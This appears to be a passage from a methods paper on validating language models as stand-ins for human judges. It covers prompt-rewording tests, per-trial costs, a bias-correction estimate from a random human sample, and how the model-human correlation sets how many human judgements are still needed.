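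Newsom's 30 answers are also weaker evidence than 30 independent answers would be, because asking one model ten times shows how consistent it is but not how well it represents English speakers. He compared the answers with dictionaries and his own impressions, but neither shows how ordinary readers understand the words. The aim here is to find what the words mean to those readers, which requires comparing the answers with their judgements.

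### What a validated substitute makes possible

Researchers can answer both objections with tests. They can measure instability by rewording the same questions. Jedryszek and Crook tried four phrasings on their control features, and the judge's accuracy ranged from 85% to 97%. Human answers also depend on how researchers ask, as James Russell showed with his lists of emotion words. Researchers can check whether a model reflects what people understand by giving the same items to the model and to people.

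If a model passes the test for replacing human judges, researchers can use far more items and controls than in a study with people alone. The 5,640 protein trials cost $28.76, about half a cent each, so it was cheap to check for cues in the marks and to analyse trials with matching amino acids separately. Researchers could also use an automatic score to extend Colin and colleagues' control for elimination from two image models to all nine, once they had shown that the score matches people's judgements when the references are uninformative.

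Researchers can also use a few human judgements to correct a model's bias. The model judges every feature, people judge a random sample, and the estimate of the average human score is:

estimate = model's average on all features + average of (human score − model score) in the sample

Suppose a model averages 50% on 10,000 features. In a random sample of 200 of them, people average 65% and the model 52%, a gap of 13 points. Adding that gap to the model's 50% gives an estimate of 63% for the human average on all 10,000.

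How much human work a model judge saves depends on the correlation ρ between its scores and people's. If both sets of scores have the same variance across features, people need to judge about 2(1 − ρ) times as many features as they would without the model to reach the same precision. With Claude's correlation of 0.84, that is about a third as many. The score based on similar excerpts has a correlation of 0.48, which saves nothing. People need to judge a sample of the features under study, and a new sample whenever the researchers change the model judge or the kind of feature.
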